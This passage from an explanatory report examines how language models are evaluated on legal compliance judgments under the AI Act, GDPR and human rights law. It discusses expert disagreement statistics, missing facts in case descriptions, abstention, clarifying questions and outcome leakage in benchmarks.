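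Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the median of the three experts' scores. The kappa in the table is weighted, so an error of four points counts 16 times as much as an error of one point. A positive bias means the model rated the systems as more compliant than the experts did.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average error, in points | Bias |
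|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all but 7 of the 120 excerpts within one point of the experts' median. o3-mini gave scores above the median on 54.2% of the excerpts and below it on only 1.7%, so a company that relied on it could easily be falsely reassured.

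Gemini's 0.863 is not directly comparable to the experts' 0.651, because Gemini was compared with the median of the experts' scores, while the experts were compared with each other. The median reduces the effect of an unusually strict or lenient expert, so it is easier to match than one expert's scores. A fairer comparison would measure how well each expert matches the other two, and how well the model matches the same two experts.

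The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. The three experts gave the credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5, so the median is 5. A model that answers 5 gets full credit, while a model that answers 1 gets the largest possible error, even though one of the experts also answered 1.

### Divided judges and model confidence

Judges' votes on the same case also record expert disagreement. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) adds vote counts to about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A case can allege violations of several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges vote on each article. They split on about 7% of the 17,604 combinations of case and article. In the seven-judge chambers, about 60% of the split votes had only one dissenter.

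These votes do not show how often the law was unclear. Judges discuss a case before they vote, which can resolve some disagreements, and some judges may join a majority they have doubts about. The experts who scored the AI Act excerpts gave separate scores, so their rate of disagreement is not directly comparable to the judges'.

The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small language model from 2020, to predict whether the court would find a violation. Its F1 score was lower when the judges split (53.7%) than when they were unanimous (69.3%), but how difficult a case was for the model had almost no correlation with how divided the judges were (−0.07).

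The researchers also compared the model's confidence with the judges' votes. If five of seven judges find a violation, the share is 71%. A model that gives a violation a 95% probability is 0.24 away from the judges. The table shows the average distance for three versions of LegalBERT:

| Version | Unanimous votes | Split votes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Training on the judges' vote shares | 0.25 | 0.41 |
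| Standard training, with confidence scaled down | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Training the model on how the judges had voted barely helped. Scaling down its confidence reduced the distance on split votes but increased it on unanimous ones, because the adjustment lowered the model's confidence in nearly every case without helping it identify which cases would divide the judges.

Current language models are much stronger than LegalBERT and may do better. In the Supreme Court study, Zheng and colleagues also asked models and three law-trained annotators to describe the approach behind each opinion, with "unknown or hard to say" as an option. All ten models chose that option more often on questions where the annotators disagreed. However, the models were describing existing opinions, not deciding cases.

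### Low kappa with high raw agreement

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyze recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. The court considers, in four steps, whether the state interfered with someone's expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, checked whether the model's analysis included each step.

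All three students agreed in 229 of 240 checks. In the other 11, two of the three agreed. Pairwise agreement was therefore about 97%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.14.

The cause is the same as in the lawyers' mostly prohibited cases. The averages in the study imply that the students marked a step as missing only 13 times in 720 individual ratings. At that rate, chance alone would produce agreement of about 96.45%, and the actual figure was 96.94%:

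kappa = (0.9694 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645) ≈ 0.14

Raina and colleagues call the low kappa a known artifact, and the students did not disagree often. But the low value still matters because all 13 "missing" ratings came from the 11 disputed checks, so the students never unanimously found a step missing. Their ratings show that GPT-5.4 nearly always included the four steps, but provide little evidence that students can reliably identify an omission.

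The students also rated how thorough each step was, from 1 to 5. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09 because most ratings were 4 or 5. Three language models rated the same analyses and agreed with one another more closely (alpha of 0.41), but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Because models tend to share mistakes, a panel of them is a poor substitute for human raters.

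### Are precise rules easier for models?

If unclear law causes errors, models should do better on precise rules than on rules that depend on intent or context. Results in *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) seem to fit this idea. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect violations of Chinese financial regulations in chatbot conversations. On users' requests, its F1 score was 96.34% for data security and IT violations but 82.11% for corruption and benefit transfer. They explain that the first category has clear procedural rules, while the second requires judgment about intent and context.

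The share of violations in each category offers another explanation. In the data security category, 95.5% of the requests are violations. A program that reported every request there would have an F1 score of 97.7%, higher than FinGuard's. The table makes the same comparison for two other categories and adds Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger general-purpose model:

| Category | Requests that are violations | F1 if every request is reported | FinGuard F1 | Qwen3.5-397B F1 |
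|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and IT | 95.5% | 97.7% | 96.3% | 77.7% |
| Accounts and payments | 61.9% | 76.5% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Corruption and benefit transfer | 61.0% | 75.8% | 82.1% | 78.4% |

Accounts and corruption make a better comparison, because they have almost the same share of violations. FinGuard scored nearly 11 points higher on accounts than on corruption, which fits the researchers' explanation if the rules on accounts are more precise. But Qwen3.5-397B scored higher on corruption than on either of the other categories. The precision of a rule may matter, but it is unclear from these scores how much.

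Three financial experts labeled 1,050 conversations and initially agreed on 86.9% of them. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 conversations on which they still disagreed. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes cases in which a user might most want help. Other testers avoid disputed labels from the start by using single-violation tests.

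### Changes in the prompt

A model's reading of a case can also change with the wording of the prompt. Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" when it scored documents under the AI Act. This reduced its tendency to overestimate compliance, but its scores matched the experts' less well on the other three measures, so the model became stricter without getting better at identifying which documents fell short. In a borderline case, such an instruction could change the model's answer from "permitted" to "prohibited" even though the law and the facts were the same.

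Raina and colleagues compared prompts with different amounts of legal guidance. One gave GPT-5.4 no method for analyzing the case, another included an expert's description of the four steps, and a third had the model work out the steps from the court's official guide. The expert's description raised the students' average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45. The verdicts hardly changed, with accuracy at 82% without a method and 77% with either kind of guidance, a difference of one case out of 22.

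That stability is not very reassuring. The model's verdicts may have stayed the same because it usually predicted a violation, whatever the prompt. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting one would have been as accurate as GPT-5.4 with the expert's guidance.

How a user describes the facts may also affect a model's judgment. In one request from the FinGuard benchmark, a company wants to make its payment system less strict with certain partners, and adds that it is not trying to bypass compliance. The experts labeled the request a violation, but Qwen3.5-397B and two smaller models judged it safe. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the cooperative wording. They do not report testing the same request without the reassurance, so the models might have missed the violation anyway.

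A tester can check whether wording affects the verdict by rewording the prompt several times while keeping the law and the facts the same. If the verdict changes, the tester should not treat any single answer as firm. The check cannot show whether the verdict changed because the law is unclear or because the model is unreliable.

### Why experts disagree

Experts can disagree because the law is unclear, because they read the facts differently, or because one of them has made a mistake. Better models would help with some of these causes more than others:

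| Cause | Example at the call center | What a better model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear law | Lawyers disagree about whether preventing fights between colleagues is a "safety reason" | Explain the possible readings and predict which one a court would choose |
| Different readings of the facts | Lawyers agree that consent must be free, but not on whether employees felt able to refuse | Find the evidence for each reading |
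| Error | A lawyer overlooks a sentence saying that the scores affect bonuses | Find the sentence |

Real disagreements often have more than one cause. In the human rights study, GPT-5.4 analyzed *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. Its analysis suggested that the interference was unlawful, while the court accepted that it was lawful. The analysis gave weight to a lower court's ruling that Türkiye's Constitutional Court had overturned, a mistake that a better model could avoid. The case description also did not mention that the parties agreed the interference was lawful. Missing facts like this can make two assessors appear to disagree about the law.

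Discussion among experts can help distinguish disagreements caused by mistakes from those caused by unclear law. A lawyer who has overlooked a sentence will usually change the label once a colleague points it out, but two lawyers who interpret a provision differently may both keep their labels. The financial experts resolved most of their disagreements by talking, which suggests that many came from mistakes or misunderstandings, though some experts may also have given way to confident colleagues.

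Statistics on votes are less helpful. Xu and colleagues looked for features of human rights cases that were associated with divided votes. Judges disagreed more when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group, and slightly more when the accused state had a strong democratic reputation. They disagreed slightly less in "key cases", which the researchers used as a sign of unclear law. The researchers concluded that social and political context mattered more than uncertainty about the law. But the court selects key cases after it has decided them, and it may prefer those on which the judges agreed. The finding on vulnerable applicants is also doubtful, since the reported t-value of −1.89 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 the paper gives.

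Better models could reduce errors most directly, by checking every condition and catching passages that a tired reader would miss. They could also reduce some disagreements about facts by gathering evidence from across a long file, but they could not settle whether an employee felt pressured if the evidence supports both answers.

Unclear law is the hardest cause of disagreement to reduce. If Hart was right, a borderline case has no settled answer for a model to find. Dworkin thought such cases do have correct answers, and a very capable model might find them, but a tester could not confirm this by comparing the model's answers with those of experts who disagree. Either way, the model could still predict what a particular court would do, as was done with some success in the Supreme Court experiment.

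Disputed labels also limit how high a score can go. Suppose 10% of the cases in a test have two defensible verdicts, and the tester picks one at random as the label. A model that judges the other 90% correctly and always gives a defensible verdict on the disputed cases would score 95% on average. It could exceed that only by luck or by learning the labeler's preferences.

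## Facts missing from the case description

To explain why they built ContextLens, Li and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts ChatGPT's terms and conditions and starts using the chatbot. They say most language models would judge this consent valid. The verdict changes if the user is a young child in the European Union.

Article 8 of the GDPR covers consent to online services offered directly to children. A parent or guardian has to give or authorize consent for children under 16, though member states may lower this limit to as low as 13. A 12-year-old needs a parent's authorization anywhere in the EU. A 14-year-old needs it in Germany, where the limit is 16, but not in Portugal, where it is 13. The description of the ChatGPT user gives neither age nor country. It also doesn't show that the company relies on consent, and Article 8 doesn't apply if the company has another legal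 ground.

Missing context means facts that are absent from a case description and could change the verdict. Lawyers who disagree about the ChatGPT user, for example, would probably agree once they learned the user's age and country. This problem differs from an unclear rule, such as what counts as a "safety reason" under the AI Act, which lawyers may still dispute when they know every fact. An assessor can usually tell which problem a case has by asking whether further evidence, such as a document or a date of birth, would settle it, or only a court ruling or new legislation.

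Some cases are missing facts and also raise legal questions on which lawyers disagree. A description of the call center case might not mention whether employees who refused to sign lost their jobs. Even with that information, lawyers could disagree about how much pressure makes consent invalid.

### How ContextLens handles missing facts

Li and colleagues published ContextLens in April 2026. They assume that the model has to work with the description it receives and cannot ask for more. To prepare the GDPR for the system, they sorted its articles into four groups:

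| Group | GDPR articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2 and 3 | Whether the GDPR applies |
| Special conditions | 8–11, 44, 86–89 | Children's consent, sensitive data, transfers abroad, employment and other special situations |
| Common provisions | 6, 13–18, 20–22, 40, 42 | Legal grounds, people's rights, codes of conduct and certification |
| General principles | 5 | Fairness, accuracy, security and similar requirements |

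For each item, the model can answer "not sure" instead of "yes" or "no" when an article is relevant but the description doesn't give enough information. If the groups lead to different verdicts, a group higher in the table overrides a lower one.

For the AI Act, the researchers adapted an online compliance questionnaire. The model first identifies any AI system in the case, then answers ten multiple-choice questions, such as whether the company developed the system or only uses it. Its answers determine the path through a flowchart to a verdict. Eight of the questions offer "none of the above". ContextLens records every "not sure" and every "none of the above" as a possible gap in the case description.

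The priority order does not cover conflicts between regulations, and it can cause errors even within the GDPR. ContextLens lets Article 9, on sensitive data, override Article 6, on legal grounds. But in the Meta case, the CJEU examined both articles, and Meta needed both a legal ground and an exception for sensitive data. ContextLens could therefore clear a company that qualifies for an exception but has no legal ground. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some legal scholars want the two articles to apply together.

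They tested the system on 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act cases from PrivaCI-Bench, a collection of labeled cases. The table compares its accuracy with that of direct prompting:

| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.67% | 86.60% | 86.88% | 88.85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.16% | 88.11% | 92.19% | 91.87% |
| GPT-4o | 75.33% | 87.50% | 92.19% | 89.31% |
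| GPT-5 | 74.83% | 86.33% | 87.57% | 81.85% |
| o3-mini | 84.83% | 85.09% | 88.69% | 85.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.00% | 89.16% | 92.03% | 83.12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.00% | 86.31% | 90.44% | 80.89% |

ContextLens raised every model's accuracy on the AI Act but lowered almost every model's accuracy on the GDPR. With it, GPT-5 got 36 fewer GDPR cases right, which left it less than six points above a program that always answers "prohibited".

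Small differences in the table may be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy with ContextLens had a standard deviation of 2.56 points across three runs on the GDPR cases, so its drop of 2.88 points is weak evidence of a real decline. The drops of about nine points for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 are less likely to be due to chance.

The two sets of cases differ in ways that may explain the contrast. The AI Act cases are synthetic, and the questionnaire leads step by step to a verdict. The GDPR cases are real and briefly described. A complete direct prompt for one, including the instructions, averages 149 tokens, or roughly 110 words. Few descriptions that short could contain the facts needed to answer questions about legal grounds, children, transfers abroad and every right a person has over their data.

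### Which gaps could change the verdict

Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all the cases in these benchmarks lack relevant facts. On the GDPR cases, Llama-3.1-8B found at least one gap in 98.6% of descriptions, GPT-4o-mini in 99.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all of them. The three models averaged between 4.9 and 7.5 gaps per case.

The number of questions almost guarantees that the model will find gaps in a high percentage of cases. The GDPR version gives the model 32 chances to answer "not sure". If it gave that answer to each question with probability q, independently of the others, it would find at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − q)³², which is 81% when q is 5% and 97% when q is 10%. Real answers are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model could find gaps in nearly every case even if it rarely answered "not sure".

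The AI Act figures, between 98.3% and 100%, have another weakness because ContextLens counts "none of the above" as missing context even when it is the correct answer. One question is whether the AI system belongs to any of several high-risk categories, such as civil aviation security. For a program that recommends recipes, the correct answer is "none of the above".

Two graduate students with legal training checked whether the gaps were plausible. They agreed perfectly with each model on the GDPR (Cohen's kappa of 1), but the three models agreed poorly with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.21). Both results make sense if the students accepted any gap that was absent from the description. For example, a description of a bank's data breach might omit the bank's retention periods and its customers' ages, neither of which necessarily affects the verdict. One model could list the first and another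 the second, and the students would accept both.

An assessor can test whether a gap matters by filling it with each possible answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose the description of the call center omits how long the company keeps its recordings. The company infers employees' emotions to set bonuses, which is prohibited whether it keeps the recordings for a week or ten years. If the description omitted the bonuses instead, the gap would matter, because the company might be using the emotion scores for safety.

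A finding of "prohibited" can stand even when many facts are missing, because one established violation is enough. Only facts about that violation, including its exceptions and the regulation's scope, could overturn it. A finding of "permitted" is less secure, since any duty left unexamined may have been breached.

Some missing facts matter only in combination. If a company might have either consent or a contract as its legal ground, learning that it lacks consent doesn't decide the case until the assessor also knows whether it has a contract. Checking every combination of answers for k missing yes-or-no facts takes 2ᵏ verdicts, which is 32 verdicts for five facts and more than four billion for 32 facts. In practice, the structure of the rules removes most of these combinations.

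*QuestBench* (2025) tests a simpler form of this problem, in which a model has to find the one missing fact needed to solve a logic or math problem. According to *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), models chose the right question to ask only 40–50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete versions of the problems.

Legal tests can also ensure that each missing fact matters. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) starts with 58 legal queries and removes important facts to create 144 incomplete versions. *Thomson* (2026) describes a similar test with one to six missing facts per query. In one example, a goat injures two farmhands, but the description omits who owned the goat and which US state's law applies. The scoring uses F2, which penalizes overlooking a missing fact more than listing an unnecessary one. This suits a lawyer who wants a thorough checklist, but a model can score fairly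 well even if it lists some facts that make no difference.

If missing context caused wrong judgments, wrong judgments should involve unknown facts more often than correct ones. Li and colleagues found this for GPT-4o-mini on Article 6, where 68.6% of its wrong judgments involved an unknown fact, compared with 39.9% of its correct ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two shares were almost equal (74.3% and 75.4%), and for Gemini they differed by five points. The evidence for a general effect is therefore mixed. Even for GPT-4o-mini, harder cases could have produced both more errors and more "not sure" answers.

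### The Microsoft privacy policy case

One GDPR case shows how uncertainty can lead to a finding of illegality. Microsoft updated its privacy policy and told users by email and on its website. The case is labeled "permitted", and according to its description, the changes clarified existing practices and did not reduce users' rights.

With ContextLens, Gemini 2.5 Flash considered each legal ground in Article 6. It answered "no" for legal obligation and "no" for consent, the latter because the description mentioned only that users were informed. It answered "not sure" for contract, because the description didn't make clear whether Microsoft needed the data to provide its service. The system found no provision that permitted the conduct and gave the verdict "prohibited".

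The error began with the answer "no". "Not sure" would have been more accurate, because the description doesn't mention whether users had consented to the processing earlier. The system then treated the lack of a confirmed ground as a violation, even though the contract ground had not been ruled out.

A rule for combining answers can preserve the uncertainty instead:

| Type of test | "Yes" if | "No" if | Otherwise |
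|---|---|---|---|
| Any one condition is enough | At least one answer is "yes" | Every answer is "no" | Not sure |
| All conditions are necessary | Every answer is "yes" | At least one answer is "no" | Not sure |

Article 6 requires only one ground, so "no", "not sure" and "no" combine to "not sure". The assessor would then know to ask Microsoft why it needed the data.

The label may also not concern legal grounds at all, since the description is mainly about whether Microsoft informed its users. "Permitted" may be the right answer to that question without settling whether Microsoft had a legal ground for everything in the policy. Li and colleagues themselves think the conduct may have been prohibited.

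They chose "prohibited" as the default when the system finds no reason to permit or prohibit the conduct. They think clearing a real violation does more damage than flagging lawful conduct, and that a person should review a "prohibited" verdict that results from uncertainty. This policy is reasonable for deciding which cases to review, but less suitable for a benchmark, which scores "probably illegal" and "not enough information" as the same answer.

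Defaulting to "prohibited" accounts for only part of the drop in GDPR accuracy. Gemini found no reason either way in 31 cases, and the published accuracy figures imply that the default was correct in 14 of them and wrong in 17. But Gemini gave 56 fewer correct answers with ContextLens than with direct prompting. Most of the loss must have come from cases in which the system found a reason for its verdict, but either the reason or the label was wrong.

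Models can also fill a gap with an assumption that favors the company. In another case, a doctor's website gave information and services to patients but had no privacy policy. DeepSeek-R1's output went back and forth on the legal ground, suggested that the doctor might need the data to arrange appointments, and accepted contract as the ground. ContextLens then answered "permitted", although the label was "prohibited". Even a valid contract would not have excused the doctor's failure to tell users how the website handled their data.

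### Burdens of proof

Courts often have to decide cases without knowing important facts. When nobody has proved a point, the burden of proof determines who loses on it. Usually, people have to prove the facts they rely on. A worker who claims unpaid wages has to show that they did the work, and an employer who says it has already paid has to show the payment. A separate rule, the standard of proof, determines how convincing the evidence must be. In many countries, criminal cases require stronger evidence than civil ones.

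The GDPR places much of the burden of proof on the controller, such as the company that runs the call center. Under Article 5(2), a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the general principles, which include lawfulness. Under Article 7(1), a controller that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If the call center has lost its signed forms and has no other evidence, it cannot rely on consent, even if every employee did sign.

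The other side may have to prove other facts. An authority that wants to fine the call center under the AI Act would normally have to show that the software infers emotions. If the call center argues that it used the software for safety, it would normally have to support that claim. Missing evidence can therefore help or harm the call center, depending on which fact is missing.

These rules seem to support ContextLens's default of "prohibited", since a controller that cannot demonstrate compliance is in breach. But a short description is different from a complete case file. In the Microsoft case, nothing suggests that anyone asked the company for its legal ground. An assessor should distinguish between three situations:

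| Evidence on consent at the call center | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The company produced signed forms and proof that employees could refuse freely | Consent may be valid |
| The authority asked for evidence and the company had none | The company cannot rely on consent |
| The description does not mention consent | No conclusion yet, so ask the company |

A model can distinguish the last two situations only if the description includes what the authority requested and what the company supplied. It also needs the purpose of the assessment, because a company checking its own software before launch can treat every unproved condition as a problem to fix, but a regulator about to announce a violation cannot do so.

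Burdens of proof also affect reference labels. A court may dismiss a worker's claim because the worker couldn't prove the hours worked, even if the employer never paid for them. A benchmark that then labels the employer's conduct "permitted" treats a lack of evidence as proof that the conduct was lawful.

### What people leave out

People without legal training may not know which facts matter. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that most legal benchmarks hide this problem because experts have already selected and organized the facts. They review research on people who represent themselves in American courts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, judges and court clerks reported that such people often omit important information or bury it in a long story. In another study, lay participants and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts, and the lay participants reported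 the legally relevant details less effectively, though there were exceptions in both groups.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions more directly. Sixteen undergraduates in China, half of them law majors, were each given 50 civil cases. They read each case for two minutes, then described it from memory to a legal assistant and asked whether the claims would succeed. Legal experts had identified two key details in each case beforehand.

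The law majors included 86.6% of the key details and the students without legal training included 68.1%, although their descriptions were nearly the same length. Students without legal training left out at least one key detail in 176 of their 400 descriptions, and law majors did so in 83 of their 400. The students were recalling a stranger's case, so some omissions may be due more to forgetting than to misjudging what mattered. People describing their own disputes would remember more, but they might leave out facts that hurt their side.

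Compliance assessments could have the same problem. A product manager who describes the call center's software may mention its accuracy and forget the bonuses, because nobody has explained that the purpose of the scores affects their legality. Retrieval does not fix this. *Learning When Not to Decide* points out that giving a model the legal standard for "willful misconduct" doesn't ensure that it will detect when the facts are insufficient to apply it.

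### Whether models withhold a verdict

A model that notices a missing fact can abstain, or decline to give a definite answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers also created incomplete math and science questions by deleting the information before the final question.

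Models often answered even when the case description lacked facts they needed. Larger versions of Llama abstained hardly more often than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models sometimes invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

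These results are a poor guide to current legal AI systems because the models included GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, and none of the datasets was about law. The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on how developers train the model. A September 2026 paper reports that *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*.

Scoring can encourage models to guess. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites the argument that models avoid admitting uncertainty because tests reward guessing more. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − c(1 − p), which is better than abstaining only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any answer that has some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. With a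 penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A compliance test that accepts only "permitted", "prohibited" or "not applicable", and has no penalty for errors, never rewards a model for reporting that it lacks a fact.

Researchers also count abstentions differently. AbstentionBench's abstentions include replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of a question. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) classifies a reply as an attempted answer if it reaches a legal conclusion, whatever its caveats. If a model replied that a user's consent was probably valid but that this depended on the user's age, AbstentionBench could count the reply as an abstention, while the 2026 paper would count it as an attempted answer. Abstention rates from the two methods are not comparable.

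In *LexPilot*, the researchers used four categories to classify replies to the students' incomplete descriptions:

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that information is missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives advice for different possible facts | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice and ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicts the verdict | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

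Zhang, Li and colleagues emphasize how rarely the models stated that information was missing. But advice that covers the different possibilities also accounts for the missing information, and may be more useful than just asking for details. If both kinds of response count as reasonable, the models responded reasonably to 32% to 41% of the descriptions.

In another reply, Kimi-K2.5 told a farmer that he could certainly sue a neighbor for taking 500 bundles of cornstalks worth 4,500 yuan. The farmer had mentioned signing a document after the police mediated an earlier dispute with the neighbor, but he hadn't given its terms. If he had agreed to give up the cornstalks, he might have had no claim.

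### Asking for the missing facts

Unlike ContextLens, a chatbot can ask the user for more information, but models seldom do so unless specifically instructed. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on ambiguous questions and found that they typically answered more than 95% of the time and rarely asked for clarification, although Claude models asked more often than others.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole consultation, using interviews based on 461 Chinese and American court cases. Another model plays the client, who knows only one side of the story. The tested model can speak to the client up to ten times before it writes a legal memo. The benchmark measures the share of relevant facts the model collected (fact coverage) and the share of expert-recommended follow-up questions it asked (inquiry).

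GLM-5.1 scored 0.766 on fact coverage but only 0.360 on inquiry. A model can collect many facts because the client volunteers them, yet never check the ones that matter most. GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models overall, scored 0.837 on fact coverage and 0.576 on inquiry. Its legal reasoning score, which measures whether the memo interpreted the facts and resolved the legal issues correctly, was only 0.562.

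Models did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk or deferred to the lawyer than with cooperative ones. Clients who challenged the lawyer caused less trouble. In a dispute over an online report and a photo, a reluctant client gave Kimi-K2.6 short, evasive answers. The model treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photo as identifiable, though the client had established neither. It covered 82% of the facts but interpreted none of them correctly.

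Clients also present beliefs as facts. In a case about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but built its memo on the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages. It did not first establish whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. At the call center, a manager might report that all employees "agreed" to the recordings. An assessor who doesn't ask what happened to those who refused is treating a legal conclusion as a fact. *PLawBench* (2026) found a related weakness in 183 low-scoring legal consultations, in which models often failed to seek evidence for key facts.

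Models can also ask for information they don't need. The *LexPilot* benchmark contains complete and incomplete versions of 432 Chinese civil cases, and its prompt tells the model to ask a question only if it needs to. Claude Opus 5, the best model at this task, recognized 84% of the incomplete descriptions but also treated 39% of the complete ones as incomplete. Since the test contains equal numbers of each, nearly a third of the model's requests for information were unnecessary.

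The researchers then measured how questions affected the models' predictions of the court's decision on each claim. The table shows weighted kappas for agreement with the court. The researchers arranged the conversations so that the model obtained the missing facts under "useful questions" but not under "irrelevant questions".

| Model | No questions | Irrelevant questions | Model's own questions | Useful questions | Complete description |
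|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

By asking its own questions, Claude Opus 5 recovered about 40% of the difference in performance between an incomplete and a complete description, and GPT-5.6-Sol recovered about 26%. Asking irrelevant questions led to worse results than asking none, perhaps because the extra conversation distracted the models. *Learning When Not to Decide* cites a similar result from medicine, where prompting models to ask questions lowered their performance by 11% compared with an immediate diagnosis.

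Even when the models obtained the missing facts by asking useful questions, they did worse than with a complete description. This may be because they had to piece together facts scattered across a conversation. The complete descriptions may also contain helpful details that the researchers had not marked as essential. No model scored above 0.65 even with a complete description, so missing facts cannot explain most of the remaining errors.

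Real users may be harder to question than the simulated ones, who normally answered accurately and immediately. When the simulated user first gave a wrong or incomplete answer and corrected it later, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.450, close to its score without asking any questions.

Another approach is to make answering easier. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *I Don't Know What to Say*, developed a system that generates a questionnaire for each legal query, so that users don't have to work out which details to add. For compliance, a company could prepare many of the questions in advance from the conditions and exceptions in each provision. For workplace software, it could use a form to ask every applicant whether the system infers emotions, what the scores affect, and what happens to an employee who refuses.

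## Real case descriptions that reveal the outcome

A case description can leave out facts that matter, but it can also include facts that reveal the outcome. Suppose an employee complains to the data protection authority about the call center's consent form. A lawyer who reads the complaint learns what the form said and that the employee felt pressured. The authority's decision, issued two years later, might state that "applicants who did not sign lost their job offers". The company may have denied this throughout the investigation, but the decision presents it as fact because the authority has settled the point. A lawyer who reads the decision can therefore guess that the consent was invalid.

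Outcome leakage is wording in a case description that reveals how the case ended. It can be explicit, such as "the claim succeeds", or indirect, such as "the company failed to show", which implies that the company had to prove something and did not. A judge's choice of facts can also reveal the outcome. For example, a judge who rules for the employee has reason to describe pressure on the employee at length and leave out a meeting at which managers invited questions. Deleting phrases cannot fully solve the problem, because no single phrase in such a description reveals the outcome.

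A case can therefore describe real events and still be easy to assess. Assessing it is a realistic task only if the assessor sees just what people knew before the decision, such as the complaint, the company's reply and the documents each side produced. Published judgments describe real events but rarely meet this condition.

If a test is meant to measure only whether a model can apply a rule to agreed facts, the facts found by a court are the right input. But a high score on that test doesn't show that the model could have established those facts or picked out the important ones from a full case file.

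### Predicting a decision from its own text

Research on predicting court judgments has had this problem for years. Only 12 of the 171 papers in Medvedeva and Mcbride's review really predicted court decisions. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) explain in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that many of the others had a program "predict" the verdict from the text of the final judgment, which contains the verdict. Accuracy was much lower in the few papers that made real predictions.

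Comparing papers mixes different courts and methods, so a cleaner test keeps the court the same. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment that did this for the European Court of Human Rights. Models did worse when they learned from documents written before the judgment instead of from summaries of the judgment. The earlier documents did not leak the outcome, but they may also have lacked evidence that the court later considered, so either difference could explain the drop.

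*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* built a realistic prediction task from 835,190 filings and orders in 102,721 American civil cases. At each filing, a model estimated whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It received nothing filed on or after the date of the final outcome, and it could compare a case only with cases that had ended before that case began. Its forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with about 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time. Some disputes are predictable in advance, so a high score alone does not prove that the case descriptions revealed the outcome.

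### The employment tribunal study

Watson and colleagues measured leakage in 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The decisions covered 33,158 claims, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. A program had to predict whether the worker won, lost or got some other result from a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 words long on average. A language model had written the summaries from the final decisions, with instructions designed to keep the outcome out. Human readers still found revealing language in 26% of the 1,128 test claims.

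One of the best programs was very simple. It looked only at three-word phrases, from a list of 5,000 common ones. The researchers had DeepSeek pick out the phrases that seemed to reveal the result, and it chose 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". They then trained and tested the program with and without these phrases:

| Version of the program | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
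| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested with the 200 masked | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 | 61.62 |

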